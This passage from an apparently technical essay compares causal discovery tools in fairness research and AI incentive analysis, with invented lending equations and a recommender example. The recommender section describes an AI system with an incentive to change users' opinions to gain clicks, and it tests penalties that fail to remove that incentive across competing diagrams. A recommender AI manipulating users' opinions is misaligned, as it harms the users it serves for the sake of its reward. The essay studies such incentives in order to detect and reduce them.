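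| Learn a graph from observations | PC, GES and FCI, bootstrapped graphs, clusters | Left to future work by Kenton and colleagues | Absent from agent research |
| Learn a graph from experiments | Experiments on single decisions only | Leave-one-out discovery, inferring causal beliefs from bets | Absent from fairness research |
| Weight possibilities by probability | FairPFN | Causal Bayesian games, Agents and Devices | Apparently devised separately |

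The last row is the least certain. All three methods use probabilities in a standard Bayesian way, but FairPFN applies them to causal models, causal Bayesian games apply them to the players' own beliefs, and Agents and Devices applies them to two explanations of behaviour. None of these methods depends on the others, so it is reasonable to guess that they were invented separately.

Most of the other differences follow from what researchers can change. In a fairness problem, the prediction is usually the best understood variable. Chikahara notes that the equations for a person's features are unknown, whereas the rule for the prediction is known because it is the trained model. An auditor can run that model on any input but cannot assign someone a different race at birth and observe which school they attend.

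Agent researchers, by contrast, can often change a simulated environment as they like, but they do not know how the system will adapt or what its goal is. They can find out by retraining it in the altered environment. Kenton and colleagues write that access to experimental data makes it trivial to identify the effects of interventions, so they can concentrate on labelling decisions and utilities. Because they do not need to choose among Markov equivalent graphs, they have little use for a predictor that works under all of them.

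If this explanation is right, agent researchers who cannot experiment will probably use the same tools as fairness researchers. The work of Bellot and colleagues fits this prediction, because they use bounds in a setting where the observer can only watch an agent.

The designers of an AI system know many of the arrows in its causal diagram because they built the system, whereas fairness researchers study relationships that nobody designed, such as those between race, schooling and income. This difference may explain why incentive researchers were content to assume a single diagram for several years, although the mistake about the recommender came from a part of the diagram that described people.

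### Independent mechanisms in hiring and lending data

The warning from Kenton and colleagues about the principle of independent causal mechanisms could apply to many fairness datasets, because hiring and lending records come from people who adapt to one another. Whether the problem undermines a fairness analysis depends on the discovery method the analyst uses.

Some methods rely on the principle directly. Kenton and colleagues cite work by Dominik Janzing and others on inferring which of two variables is the cause. These methods look for a direction in which the distribution of the cause carries no information about how the effect depends on it. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a credit score of at least 600, and applicants with a score of 595 learn about the rule and pay off a credit card to reach 600. The data then contain unusually few scores just below 600 and unusually many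 at or just above it. Scores still cause approvals, but their distribution now carries information about the approval rule. A method that assumes the distribution and the rule are unrelated may therefore reject the correct direction.

PC, GES and FCI do not compare mechanisms in this way, and neither does BOSS, the algorithm that Valério and colleagues use. The assumptions they list for BOSS include faithfulness and no selection bias, but not independent mechanisms. The warning therefore does not apply directly to the discovery methods that fairness researchers use most.

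It can still apply indirectly, because an agent that adapts can violate faithfulness. Here is an invented example. A lender sees an applicant's income I and chooses the size of the loan L. A larger loan raises the risk of default Y, and a higher income lowers it. The lender wants applicants at every income level to have the same average risk, so it lends more to people who earn more:

L = I + V

Y = L − I + E

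V stands for the lender's other reasons for offering a larger loan, and E for everything else that affects default. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = V + E. If I, V and E are independent, then income and default are also independent, even though income directly reduces the risk of default.

PC would make two mistakes with these data:

1. It would remove the connection between income and default, because the two are independent.
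2. Loan size would still have a connection to each of them. Since income and default are independent without holding loan size fixed, PC would conclude that both influence loan size (I→L←Y).

An analyst who believed this graph would expect a new lending policy to have no effect on defaults. Knowing that loans come before defaults would rule out the reversed arrow, but it would not show that the missing arrow belongs in the graph.

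Such an exact cancellation would be an unlikely coincidence in a system without agents, but here the lender produces it on purpose. If income reduced the risk twice as much, so that Y = L − 2I + E, the lender would switch to L = 2I + V and the effects would cancel again. The rule for loans therefore depends on the rule for defaults, which is the kind of dependence between mechanisms that Kenton and colleagues describe.

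Real lenders probably do not equalise risk this precisely. Suppose the lender uses L = 0.9I + V instead, and I, V and E each have a variance of 1. The correlation between income and default is then about −0.07. A standard test would usually miss this with 300 applicants but almost always detect it with 40,000. The problem is therefore most serious in small datasets, or where someone has deliberately adjusted one variable to keep another constant.

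Kenton and colleagues suggest their own algorithm as a remedy, but it requires experiments that an auditor with only historical records cannot run. The auditor can, however, ask the lender how it set its rules and whether it revised them after seeing who defaulted.

### Testing for incentives in several diagrams

A method could also transfer from fairness research to agent research. Multi-World Fairness checks one predictor against several causal models, and an analyst could similarly check one AI system for instrumental control incentives in several causal influence diagrams.

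This may take little extra work if the only question is whether an incentive is possible. When any combination of the doubtful arrows is plausible, the analyst can include them all in one diagram, as described earlier.

Separate diagrams are useful when doubts about different arrows are linked. Suppose one expert believes that a recommender's posts change users' opinions but that clicks depend only on headlines. Another believes that opinions affect clicks but that posts do not change opinions. Neither expert's diagram has a path from posts through opinions to clicks, but a diagram combining their arrows would, and it would suggest an incentive that neither expert considers possible.

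The path test does not measure the size of an incentive, so the analyst needs equations to set a tolerance like the ε in Multi-World Fairness. For example, two earlier models of the recommender are C = 3 + D + 2O and C = 3 + 3D, where C is clicks, D is 1 for political posts, and posts determine the user's opinion (O = D). Both models predict the same number of clicks for each kind of post, but changing the user's opinion gains the system 2 clicks in the first model and none in the second.

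The designers might try to remove the incentive by subtracting a penalty of k × O from the reward. The system would still choose political posts in both models for every value of k in this table.

| Penalty k | Reward from changing the opinion, first model | Reward from changing the opinion, second model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 |

No single penalty removes the incentive in both models. A penalty of 2 removes it in the first model but gives the system a reason to avoid changing opinions in the second. That may be harmless or even welcome, but it is still an instrumental control incentive under the definition used by Everitt and colleagues. If the designers want no incentive in either direction, the best penalty of this kind is k = 1, which leaves an incentive of size 1 in each model. As in Multi-World Fairness, a solution that is exact in one model can fail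 in another. A constant reward would create no control incentive in any model, but it would also give the system no reason to recommend anything useful.

Every candidate diagram would also have to meet the earlier condition that only decision rules respond to other mechanisms. An analyst could list candidate mechanised graphs instead, but Kenton and colleagues did not extend the incentive tests to such graphs.

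*Reasoning about Causality in Games* notes that existing incentive tests cover only one agent making one decision, and presents causal games as a basis for extending them. Until someone develops that extension, an analyst cannot apply these tests to a candidate diagram with several agents, such as the one with a separate actor and critic.

The list of possible diagrams could come from unfinished experiments. Leave-one-out discovery confirms arrows much faster than it rules them out. An experimenter who stopped early would therefore have some confirmed arrows and many possible ones, and could test the remaining diagrams. They could also use the results to choose the next experiment. In the recommender example, a simulation that showed users political posts while holding their opinions at O = 0 would produce 4 clicks under the first model and 6 under the second.
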